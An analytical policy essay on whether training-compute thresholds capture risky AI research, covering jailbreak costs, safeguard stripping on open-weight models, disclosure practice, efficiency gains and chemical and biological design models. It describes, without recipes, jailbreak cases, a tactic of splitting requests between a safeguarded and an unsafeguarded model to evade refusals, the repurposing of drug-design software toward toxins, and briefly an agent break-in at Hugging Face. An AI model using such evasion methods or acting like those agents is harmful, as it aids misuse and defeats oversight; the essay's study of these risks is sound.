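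An attacker who wants an ability the model lacks has to add it, which can be expensive. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that fine-tuning raises a language model's general performance by a statistically significant amount, around 2%, only once it reaches 14.4% of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that means 1.4 × 10^24 more, or a million hours on an H100, costing $1.8 million. Research at this scale would fall below the European threshold by only a factor of about seven.

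The estimate is for general performance, however, and the same authors note that fine-tuning can improve performance on a narrow task much more. Someone with a harmful purpose may well want only a narrow skill. Bengio and colleagues say that OpenAI tested for this by adversarially fine-tuning its gpt-oss open-weight models before releasing them in August 2025. OpenAI reported, they say, that the fine-tuned models stayed below its thresholds for high capability.

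Some attacks also tamper with pre-training data. To study one properly, a group has to train a model from scratch, perhaps several times. Even the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would cost about $900,000 each time. Smaller models cost less, but the group then has to argue that the result carries over to larger ones.

### Does a threshold on the target model cover the danger?

A defender of compute thresholds can accept all these figures and still object that a jailbreak can't draw out capabilities a model doesn't have. If capability tracks training compute, the attacks worth worrying about are those on models trained with a lot of compute, and those models' developers already face legal oversight. The compute used for the paper itself would then be irrelevant.

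People who grade jailbreaks professionally reason similarly. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft severity scale that scores cyber jailbreaks on four measures: how much capability the jailbreak gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can use it, and how easily someone can find it. If the first score is zero, grading stops and the finding is classed as only informational. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published its own draft in November. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it also treats capability gain as both the floor and the ceiling of the rating.

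For a closed model the argument is fairly good, because a duty on the developer falls on somebody who can act. The developer runs the model on its own computers, so it can change the filters for every user at once. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic was able to ban accounts that had misused Claude and to strengthen its safeguards afterwards.

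The US government used this in June 2026. Days after Anthropic released Fable 5, officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Anthropic didn't immediately fix the flaw and disable access, and the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model. The company then shut off all public access. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June, nearly three weeks after imposing them, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the Commerce Secretary as saying that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively.

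The department used export controls, though, without relying on a compute threshold, and its stated reason was the jailbreak. The episode also shows that the target model's capability sets a maximum for the harm from a jailbreak, and that the actual harm can be far lower. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the severity of the flaw from the start. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* says that less capable models, including the open Kimi K2.7, could find the same security holes. If that is right, the jailbreak of a very powerful model gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had a stake in the outcome and tested only a handful of models, but its grading scale would produce the same kind of answer.

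Training compute also doesn't measure how well a model's safeguards hold. FAR.AI described all four models in its test as leading models, yet the cost of breaking their safeguards differed more than two-hundredfold. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from very large developers and are probably above the legal thresholds. If so, the thresholds didn't prevent a universal jailbreak from costing less than $300.

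The argument fails outright for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Hosting sites can take down their copies, which stops many casual users, but nobody can recall the rest, and the developer can't repair them. Suppose the developer trained such a model above 10^26 operations, followed every rule and tested it carefully. A year later, somebody publishes a cheaper way of removing its safeguards. The model's training compute and the developer's duties haven't changed, but every downloaded copy is now more dangerous.

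Training-compute thresholds also fail when the model being attacked falls below them. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was trained with about one-twelfth of the compute set by the European threshold and 1/120 of that set by California's. It isn't dangerous by present standards, but developers now get more capability out of the same compute, and Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

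A model's own abilities may not limit the harm it can do if an attacker pairs it with a stronger model. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes an attacker with two models, a weaker open one without safeguards and a stronger closed one with them. The attacker uses the closed model for requests that look innocent and the open one for those the closed model would refuse. A paper that strips the safeguards from a modest model may therefore be more useful to an attacker than that model's abilities suggest. This is a threat model, and how much the pairing adds in practice will depend on the task and on how well the closed model's developer detects it.

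### What defenders gain from published attacks

Publishing an attack helps people defend against it, and there is some evidence that this works for closed models. Developers make models more robust by training them against known attacks, which Bengio and colleagues point out requires specific examples of the failure. In the study of open-weight defences, adding the study's own attack to the safety training made both that attack and harmful fine-tuning less successful.

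FAR.AI also found that every weakness belonged to a known class of attack, and that at least one developer was already using a defence against each one. It credits the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment. It also says that anyone could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks in public forums and code repositories in about fifteen minutes. Attackers and defenders had both used the same public knowledge, and the models that were broken were the ones whose developers hadn't used it.

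Cybersecurity has a longer record of disclosing flaws. Anthropic repeats the profession's view that responsibly disclosing a software flaw helps defenders more than attackers. That view assumes the vendor can fix the flaw. Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks lets graders raise a rating when a jailbreak exploits something fundamental that will take a long time to fix, which fairly describes the problem with open weights.

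Safeguards can also hinder defenders. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, the guardrails on closed models misclassified the investigators' work as an attack and blocked it, and Hugging Face used open-weight models to help. So a method for loosening safeguards has some legitimate users. Hugging Face's case shows a need for more permissive models, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should publish the method.

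### Telling the developer first

Authors can keep much of the benefit and reduce the risk by telling the developer before they publish. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), which came from work with the UK's AI Security Institute, presents a new class of attack on safeguards that AI companies use. At least six weeks before publication, the researchers told the two companies whose products they had tested. Both companies reproduced the attack and began work on countermeasures, and the paper leaves out the code and significant details of the method. *XOXO* (2025) presents an attack on AI coding assistants. Its authors reported the flaw to GitHub before publishing and believe, from their own later tests, that GitHub has fixed it.

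Both accounts come from the attackers, and in the first case work on countermeasures was still under way. They support private warning more than publication, since GitHub could have fixed its flaw without anyone else hearing of it. Publication also alerts other developers to the attack.

Outside researchers who find a jailbreak often have nobody to report it to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, both require researchers to sign non-disclosure agreements that can stop them from ever publishing. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is more open, since anyone can submit and researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing. Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes. In October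 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

The two authors want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, warn every affected company at once and let the researcher publish after a limited embargo. Cybersecurity has had a similar body, CERT/CC, since 1988. The Frontier Model Forum already has a channel through which its six member companies share information about threats, but xAI isn't a member, and neither are the Chinese developers of many open-weight models.

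An embargo does much less to protect an open-weight model. The developer can use the warning to strengthen its next release, but the copies already in circulation will be just as vulnerable when the six weeks are over.

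## Papers that make training more efficient

A paper on training efficiency might describe a better way to arrange a model's layers or to clean its training text. It gives an attacker nothing to use straight away, and researchers usually test the idea on models too weak to help anyone do harm. But once developers adopt the method, they need fewer operations to reach any given level of capability, including dangerous levels, while the threshold in the statute stays the same.

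Two models from 2024 show how large the effect can be. Meta's Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model released in July, took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train on H100 chips. DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December, took 2.788 million on H800s, a version of the H100 made for export to China. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) judge the two models comparable, with DeepSeek-V3 if anything the better. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, training took about 4.4 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 and 4.0 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3. Only Llama 3.1 exceeds the European threshold of 10^25.

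The comparison probably exaggerates the trend. Some people doubt DeepSeek's reported GPU hours, and Llama 3.1 may have used more compute than a well-designed model of its day needed. But even a much smaller saving would have brought a model of that quality under the threshold.

Researchers express such savings as a compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = compute needed with the old method / compute needed with the new method, at equal performance

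Suppose a model needs 2 × 10^25 training operations before it can help plan some kind of attack. A method that makes training three times as efficient lowers that to 6.7 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold. Renting the chips would still cost over $8 million, so the method helps a small company much more than a lone attacker. Methods from efficiency papers cost far more to use than those from jailbreak papers, and the danger grows slowly as developers combine the gains from many papers.

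Some methods make training faster or cheaper without reducing the number of operations. FlashAttention, published in 2022, speeds up attention, the step in which a language model relates the words of a text to one another, by reorganising how a GPU moves data between its fast and slow memory. Sanderson and colleagues report that it makes this step two to four times faster, but they put its compute-equivalent gain at exactly 1. It lets more people afford a training run of 10^25 operations, but it doesn't bring any capability below that threshold.

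### What 36 innovations cost to develop

The most direct evidence on how much compute goes into efficiency research comes from Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California. In a study he presented at a workshop in July 2025, he listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, including those carried over from the models' predecessors. He chose innovations that developers had used, regardless of how often other researchers cited them. He estimated the compute used to develop each one from the original paper, sometimes with figures that the authors sent him.

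| Innovation | Year | Purpose | Footprint (FLOP) | Rent today at $1.80 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2017 | Adjusts parameters during training | 1.76 × 10^19 | $22 |
| Transformer | 2017 | Basic design of most language models | 4 × 10^19 | $50 |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | Keeps the numbers inside a model in a stable range | 1.37 × 10^20 | $170 |
| ZeRO | 2019 | Spreads memory across many GPUs | Negligible | Not calculated |
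| FlashAttention | 2022 | Uses GPU memory faster | 6.22 × 10^20 | $780 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | Balances model size against amount of data | 1.05 × 10^23 | $130,000 |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.85 × 10^23 | $480,000 |

The rents assume an H100. The original researchers used older chips, for the most part, and paid more.

Multi-token prediction used the most compute of the 36 papers, but it was still 26 times below the European threshold and 260 times below the Californian one. Nine of the papers used negligible compute. Barnett also estimates that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations under a regulatory cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and about half with no more than eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress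 dramatically.

Among papers that used more than negligible compute, total compute per paper grew by a factor of 2.53 a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.86 to 3.38. Performance per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more. Barnett calculated that if the trend continued, the median for such papers would reach 10^24 operations in 2028. At the same rate, it would pass 10^25 around 2030 and 10^26 around 2033. These dates extrapolate a long way from 27 papers, but they suggest that the thresholds won't always be so far above the compute this research uses.

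The 36 papers bear on a threshold in different ways. Thirteen of them, including ZeRO and FlashAttention, only rearrange a calculation, so they mainly affect who can afford a large run. The other 23 include most of the methods that could reduce the number of operations, and all 23 also have footprints below 4 × 10^23 operations.

Barnett's figures leave out failed runs, but those runs would have to be enormous to bring the totals to 10^25 operations. For the multi-token paper, the unreported compute would have to be 25 times the reported compute. For the median innovation on his list, which used about 10^21 operations, it would have to be ten thousand times the reported compute.

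The figures also leave out most later large-scale checks, but those Barnett did include weren't always much larger than the original work. The paper that introduced fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to complete a gap in a text, used 6.55 × 10^22 operations, and DeepSeek's later validation used 8.64 × 10^22. The list also omits post-training methods, such as the reinforcement learning behind recent "reasoning" models, and innovations that closed developers kept to themselves. The effect of these omissions is harder to assess. Closed developers run the largest experiments, so their unpublished research may well have used more compute, but a review of papers would not cover it in any case.

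The more serious problem for a reviewer is that Barnett started from methods that had already proved useful and worked back to their papers. The transformer paper used 10^19 or 10^20 operations, but many papers whose methods nobody used again must have needed about as many. His study shows that a compute threshold would miss the important efficiency papers, but not that a small compute footprint is a sign of importance.

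### Gains that depend on scale

Several researchers think the largest efficiency gains appear only when a developer has a lot of compute. If so, small papers and small laboratories might matter less than Barnett's list suggests.

Sanderson and colleagues divide innovations into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mostly or only in large models. From published results, they estimate a 20- to 50-fold efficiency gain for the transformer and a 7- to 11-fold gain for mixture-of-experts designs, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. They class both as compute-dependent. Compute-independent methods gave smaller gains, such as about 1.7-fold each for layer normalisation and rotary position embeddings.

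They then tested some of the methods on two small language models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Sparse attention, which reduces computation by relating each token to only some of the earlier ones, had a gain of 0.52 in the smaller model, so it made training about half as efficient. In the larger model its gain was 0.96, which is almost neutral. These results are consistent with their theory, but the method didn't make training more efficient in either model.

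The results for compute-independent methods fit less well. Gains from these methods are supposed to hold at every scale, but the combined gain from layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention fell from 3.5 in the smaller model to 1.8 in one roughly twice the size. The experiment used only two model sizes and a fixed number of training steps, so it can't show whether the gain would have kept falling.

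A larger study, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), reaches a similar conclusion using a different method. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made the training of language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where that gain came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed the improvements in a small modern transformer, one at a time and then together. They also compared it with an LSTM, the design that dominated language modelling before the transformer.

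Experiments on small models found a gain far below 22,000-fold. All the improvements tested gave a combined 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, although multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs brought the total to about 76-fold.

The rest of the gain appeared when the researchers increased the compute. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. When they extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for compute budgets in 2023, the switch to the transformer gave a 352-fold gain. The Chinchilla scaling laws, which corrected how developers divided compute between bigger models and more data, added another factor of 3.7. Smaller improvements brought the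 total gain to 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and Chinchilla account for 88% of that total.

This rests on a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer they trained had 29 million parameters. The same two changes still accounted for most of the gain when they varied the difference in slope between the curves by 25% either way. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate, so improvements they didn't test could account for some of the gap.

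Neither study shows that important discoveries need large experiments. The transformer is the biggest gain in both, and the experiments in its paper would cost about $50 today. Its advantage was visible without a huge model. Sanderson and colleagues calculate that the smaller of the paper's two models took 3.3 × 10^18 operations to match an earlier translation system that had taken 7.7 × 10^19. The Chinchilla paper's experiments were much more expensive, but they still used only about a hundredth of the compute set by the European threshold.

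Some discoveries may be harder to make with little compute. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method could look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small test and help only at larger scale, as sparse attention might. A group with four GPUs would probably drop such a method. Most innovations tested in small models gave less than a twofold gain, and some that give large gains may go unnoticed until a company tries them at scale, so it is too strong to say that papers using little compute matter most. Still, two of the most valuable papers on record used far less compute than either threshold.

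Because efficiency gains depend on scale, a laboratory that trains only small models gets a modest gain from a decade of research, while a company at the frontier may get a gain of thousands of times. This is somewhat reassuring about attackers with little hardware, but less reassuring about the legal thresholds, which apply to large-scale training, where the gains are biggest and the compute needed for a given capability may fall fastest.

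### How fast a fixed threshold erodes

If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, the compute needed for a fixed capability after t years is

C(t) = C(0) / r^t

and the time it takes to fall by a factor of F is log F / log r years. At 3 times a year, a tenfold fall takes log 10 / log 3, or 2.1 years. A capability that first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations would then be reachable with 10^25 about two years later. The answer depends heavily on r, and published estimates of r differ twentyfold. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives the range as 3 to 60 times a year.

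The rate of 3 times a year comes from the 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 4.5 to 14.3 months, or about 6.3 to 1.8 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report* rounds this to between 2 and 6.

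Part of that historical rate reflects the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which developers can't repeat. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2. Predicting how fast today's thresholds will erode therefore requires evidence from models that were already transformers.

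Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide some. They combined 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models, and related that score to training compute:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b represents the quality of the algorithms. Data from three generations of Meta's Llama models give an estimate of 0.168 for k, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed to reach a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

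This estimate is shaky because k comes from only twelve models. The first two Llama generations give yearly factors of 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1 gives 20, and Ho and colleagues don't know why. Their range is a factor of 1 to 50 a year, and at a factor of 1 the threshold wouldn't erode at all. They also assume the same rate at every scale, though they say compute requirements might be falling faster at 10^25 operations than at 10^21.

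The rate of 60× per year comes from Scher's blog post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*. Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and estimated the yearly drop in the smallest amount of training compute that reached a given benchmark score. He distinguishes this catch-up progress from progress at the frontier, and it is more relevant here because a compute threshold becomes less effective whenever somebody reproduces an old capability with less compute. Developers who are catching up can also train on the outputs of stronger models, a shortcut that Ho and colleagues tried to exclude.

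Scher weighted the score levels by how reliable he judged them to be and got an average of 57× a year, which he rounded to 60×. The median was 16×. Individual levels ranged from about 2× to 30,000× a year, so a few unusual models can change the result a lot. Scher himself expects about 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

One commenter on the post objected to the method, saying that newer models may do better partly because their developers tuned them to the benchmarks or because test questions had leaked into the training data. Reasoning models also get some of their ability from longer answers that take more compute, so part of the compute saved in training is spent when the model is used. Even so, the commenter's best guess was that the compute needed for one benchmark score would fall by a factor of about 13 over the following year, compared with Scher's forecast of 20. Both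 thought that a factor of 3 was too low for catch-up progress.

| Fall in compute per year | Basis | Time to fall tenfold | Time to fall from 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Gundlach and colleagues' total for small models, spread over 2012–2023 | 5.7 years | 22 years |
| 3 times | Pre-training estimate from 2024 | 2.1 years | 8.1 years |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 1.3 years | 5.0 years |
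| 20 times | Scher's own expectation | 9 months | 3.0 years |
| 60 times | Scher's weighted average | 7 months | 2.2 years |

The last column ends at the upper limit calculated earlier for a typical academic project. It is based on the assumption that the compute required falls at a constant rate. If efficiency gains are smaller at smaller scales, the later part of the fall would take longer than the table shows, and the compute needed for some capabilities might never fall that far. This is less of a concern for the fall from 10^26 to 10^25, which happens entirely at large scale.

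Even the lower rates are a problem for lawmakers. If training efficiency triples every year, California would have to divide its threshold by ten roughly every two years to keep it at the same level of capability. Its annual review of definitions could in principle do that, but it would come too late if efficiency rose 60-fold a year. A lower threshold would also cover many more developers, which was David Sacks's complaint about the proposed federal threshold of 10^25.

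Leading models may already be falling below the thresholds. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. If he is right, those models were not frontier models under SB 53, and deploying them didn't trigger the law's duty to publish information. Anthropic could still be a frontier developer, since one model above the threshold is enough.

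The statement is unverified, and McCandlish did not explain how the compute was counted. A figure for pre-training alone could be well below SB 53's total, which includes later training. "Most" models may also include small, cheap ones that a company sells alongside its best. Sacks had said days earlier that leading models take about 10^27 operations. Both men could be right if they were talking about different models, but each also had a position in the debate over where to set the threshold.

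### Whether the largest developers meet the dangers first

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown reply that large developers can use a more efficient method too, and combine it with far more compute than anyone else has. Large developers should therefore be the first to reach each new capability, including the dangerous ones. By the time a smaller group can train a comparable model below the threshold, a large developer training above it will have had a chance to discover the danger and warn others.

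Gundlach and colleagues conclude that new algorithms have helped developers with large budgets more than those with small ones. Efficiency research can therefore widen the biggest companies' lead even as it reduces the compute needed to reach older capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report* says that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. A group that keeps training models with 10^25 operations falls behind the frontier, although its models keep improving.

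How much warning this gives depends on how long the lead lasts. If a capability first appears at 10^27 operations, the table implies that a model trained with 10^26 could match it after 2.1 years at the slowest of Barnett's rates, or after seven months at the fastest. Open-weight releases can shorten the wait further, because they remove the need to train a model. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model for cyber tasks in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier, so in cybersecurity, at least, the warning time was already little more than half a year.

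A few months' warning can help a software company fix its products, but it is much less useful to a legislature. The large developer also has to notice the danger, which it may not do if it tests for the wrong things, and then tell somebody who can act. Even then, the smaller group that follows has no duty to test or protect its own model, because its training run is below the threshold. The reply is a good argument for examining the largest models, which was the purpose of the thresholds, but it gives no reason to think that efficiency papers are harmless.

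Publication also affects how long a lead lasts. Of the 36 innovations on Barnett's list, 29 came from industry, and competitors could read about all of them. If a company keeps an efficient method secret, its rivals have to rediscover it, which takes time even if they succeed. Once the company publishes the method, they need only the compute to apply it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, but he thinks governments could, with difficulty, undo the spread of chips.

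Barnett is writing for governments that may one day want to stop advanced AI development, and he proposes that they restrict research that raises general capabilities. That is a much larger step than reviewing a paper before publication. The methods this research produces also cut costs for universities, hospitals and people working on safety, and Barnett accepts that limiting them would delay benefits along with risks. A reviewer would have to weigh those benefits against an effect that no single paper produces alone, and that may not become visible until a developer with a thousand times more compute tries the method.

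## Chemical and biological models below the thresholds

Unlike a method for efficient training, a model that designs molecules or proteins can be hazardous without being scaled up. Large language models learn chemistry and biology from enormous amounts of general text, so their scientific ability rises roughly with training compute. A narrow scientific model learns from molecules, proteins or DNA, and the danger it poses depends mostly on its subject and its data. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, concede that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and they expect rules outside those for general-purpose AI to address part of the problem.

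### The Urbina exercise

The Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, helps run a conference every two years on how new science could affect the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. The organisers invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery company in North Carolina, to speak at the 2021 meeting about how somebody might misuse AI. The company's scientists later wrote that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us".

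The company already had software that proposes new molecules as possible drugs and normally avoids toxic ones. As an exercise, Fabio Urbina and colleagues set it to favour toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours, on the company's own server, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their target score. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), these included a known nerve agent and new molecules that appeared even more toxic.

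The published account doesn't give a number of operations, but a generous estimate is easy to make. Suppose the server had eight H100s, which weren't yet on sale:

8 × 6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s ≈ 6.9 × 10^19 FLOP.

That is about 1/145,000 of the European threshold of 10^25. The figure doesn't include the work of building the software, which the company had done for ordinary drug research.

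The researchers did all of this on a computer. They made none of the molecules and didn't check whether anyone could, and the toxicity figures were predictions. The results included known weapons, which suggests that the software was searching in the right area but doesn't show that any of the new candidates would work. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of drug design, concludes that the exercise showed how easily someone can redirect such a model, and that this hazard doesn't depend on how toxic the particular candidates really were.

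The authors left details of their approach out of the published paper, although the peer reviewers could see them. Ekins, the company's chief executive, says in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the Spiez Laboratory reviewed and approved the paper before submission, and that the editor and reviewers then made further cuts. All this happened after the software had produced its list. Ekins now asks whether the work should have been done, and wants researchers to weigh benefits against risks before they start. He also worries that restrictions on AI could become part of a broader attack on science.

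In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) agreed that redirecting such a model is trivial but thought a real threat was very unlikely. He argued that the models couldn't reliably tell whether anyone could make a molecule at a reasonable cost, and that a usable weapon needs many properties besides toxicity. Existing chemical weapons are also deadly enough that an attacker has little reason to look for new ones. He feared that alarming headlines would lead to regulation that hindered research without making anyone safer.

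His case against the practical threat was strong in 2022, but it depended partly on what models couldn't do then. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons say AI is speeding up both the planning of chemical synthesis and the prediction of toxicity, and that misuse could reduce the time and expertise needed to design toxic chemicals. This is a judgement about potential misuse, and the exercise itself still provides no evidence of a working weapon.

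The dispute did not concern the amount of compute. Von Csefalvay estimated that repurposing a drug-design model takes a few hours and about $100 of cloud computing. At the rental price assumed earlier, $100 buys about 8 × 10^19 operations, close to the compute estimate above.

### The 10^23 line for biological models

Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025, set a separate reporting threshold for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data" (strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA and proteins). The threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the order's general threshold. A training run of that size would cost about $125,000 on rented H100s, so a well-funded research group could plausibly reach it.

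Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* surveyed nearly a hundred such models soon after the order came out. It found one well above the threshold, xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the threshold.

Two better-known models followed. EvolutionaryScale, an American company, released the protein model ESM3 in June 2024 and reported training its largest version with about 1.1 × 10^24 operations. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit in California, released the DNA model Evo 2 in February 2025. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion tokens. The 6 × parameters × tokens rule puts its training compute at about 2.2 × 10^24 operations.

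| Model or exercise | Operations | Compared with 10^23 | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urbina exercise, generous estimate | 6.9 × 10^19 | 1,400 times below | 145,000 times below |
| ESM2-15B (Meta) | Between 10^22 and 10^23 | Up to 10 times below | 100 to 1,000 times below |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10^23 | 6 times above | 17 times below |
| ESM3, largest version | 1.1 × 10^24 | 11 times above | 9 times below |
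| Evo 2, largest version | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 times above | 4.5 times below |

Of the three models above the threshold, only ESM3 came from an American company while the order was in force. Developers in China finished training xTrimoPGLM-100B before President Biden signed the order, and Evo 2 appeared a month after President Trump revoked it. The threshold would also have missed the version of ESM3 that anyone can download, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is far too small to have reached 10^23 operations on the available protein data.

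The Urbina software worked on the structures of drug-like molecules, which aren't biological sequences, so the general threshold of 10^26 would have applied, and the software would have fallen below it.

Epoch AI also found a gap in the word "primarily". A language model trained with 10^25 operations typically learns from around ten trillion tokens. Its developer could add all of the about 7 billion known protein sequences, and biology would still make up a minority of the data. Such a model might match or beat a specialised one, but it would not have to be reported until it passed 10^26 operations. Galactica-120B, a language model for science, was already close to this. It used more than 10^23 operations and its training data included biological databases, but most of the data was text.

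No biological model with a published estimate has reached the thresholds that remain in law. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Its compute estimates range from about 10^17 to 10^24 operations, and the largest biological training runs were about a hundred times smaller than those of frontier models. But only a small subset of the models have estimates, and Epoch AI knows little about what drug companies build for their own use.

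The largest biological models could eventually reach the legal thresholds. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that training compute for the leading protein and DNA language models had grown about 3.7-fold a year since 2021, with a range of 2 to 6. At that rate, starting from Evo 2, the largest model would pass 10^25 in a little over a year and 10^26 in about three years. The newer database contains no sign that a model has passed 10^25 yet. Specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a tenth as much compute as the leading biological language models, and their compute was growing more slowly.

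### Why the data matter more

In the same report on 1,196 models, Epoch AI concludes that compute doesn't appear to be the main bottleneck for biological AI. Progress seems to depend more on how much good data is available, and compute may matter even less for abilities that someone could misuse. This judgement carries some weight because Epoch AI's work normally centres on compute, but Epoch AI didn't test it against any measure of danger.

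Training compute also doesn't reflect what developers leave out of the training data to make these models safer. The training data for Evo 2 and the downloadable version of ESM3 excluded certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens. If a developer trained one copy of such a model with those sequences and another with an equal quantity of harmless data in their place, both would have the same training compute, but the first would contain far more information about pathogens.

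Filtering is only a partial safeguard, because further training can restore what the filter removed if a model's parameters are public. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for only 1.4% of the biological models that weren't frontier language models, and a documented risk assessment before release for only 2.5% of all the models in its database.

Compute is an even weaker guide to hazard when models are fine-tuned. About one in five models in the database (253) started from an existing model, most commonly one from the ESM-2 family, which was the starting point for 58. Even the largest ESM-2 model in the table above falls below the old biological threshold of 10^23, so adding its training compute to that of the fine-tuning would usually still give a total below the threshold. Fine-tuning adds a small, specialised dataset, and the new model's purpose depends on what that dataset contains.

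Some of the best data may not stay public. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes agreements to train models on drug companies' private data, and suggests that this could concentrate advanced capabilities in well-resourced firms. This concentration would make the most capable biological models easier to supervise, since fewer organisations could build them. It would have little effect on existing models, because the training data is already available for 46% of those in Epoch AI's database.

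### An index of 1,131 tools

The most systematic evidence on which biological tools are worrying comes from the Global Risk Index, by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. In *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Zakaria (2026) describes how the team collected 1,131 tools in eight categories, such as protein engineering, vaccine design and predicting the properties of pathogens. Of these, 890 came from a literature search, 196 from experts and 45 from a targeted search. The team judged that 367 might be at the frontier of capability, and picked 57 for detailed assessment to cover a range of tasks, designs and abilities relevant to misuse.

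RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* scored 57 tools on what they could contribute to misuse and on how mature and available they were. It rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they should be reviewed case by case. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action. Bengio and colleagues add that 61.5% of the high-concern tools (eight of the 13) were fully open source.

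The index does not test whether compute tracks misuse potential, because compute isn't one of its criteria. Zakaria says that many biological design tools need only modest compute and can therefore escape hardware controls, but the presentation gives no compute figures for the 57 tools. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index doesn't disclose which tools it assessed, so outsiders can't easily supply the figures. Without them, we can't say how many of the 13 would have crossed 10^23.

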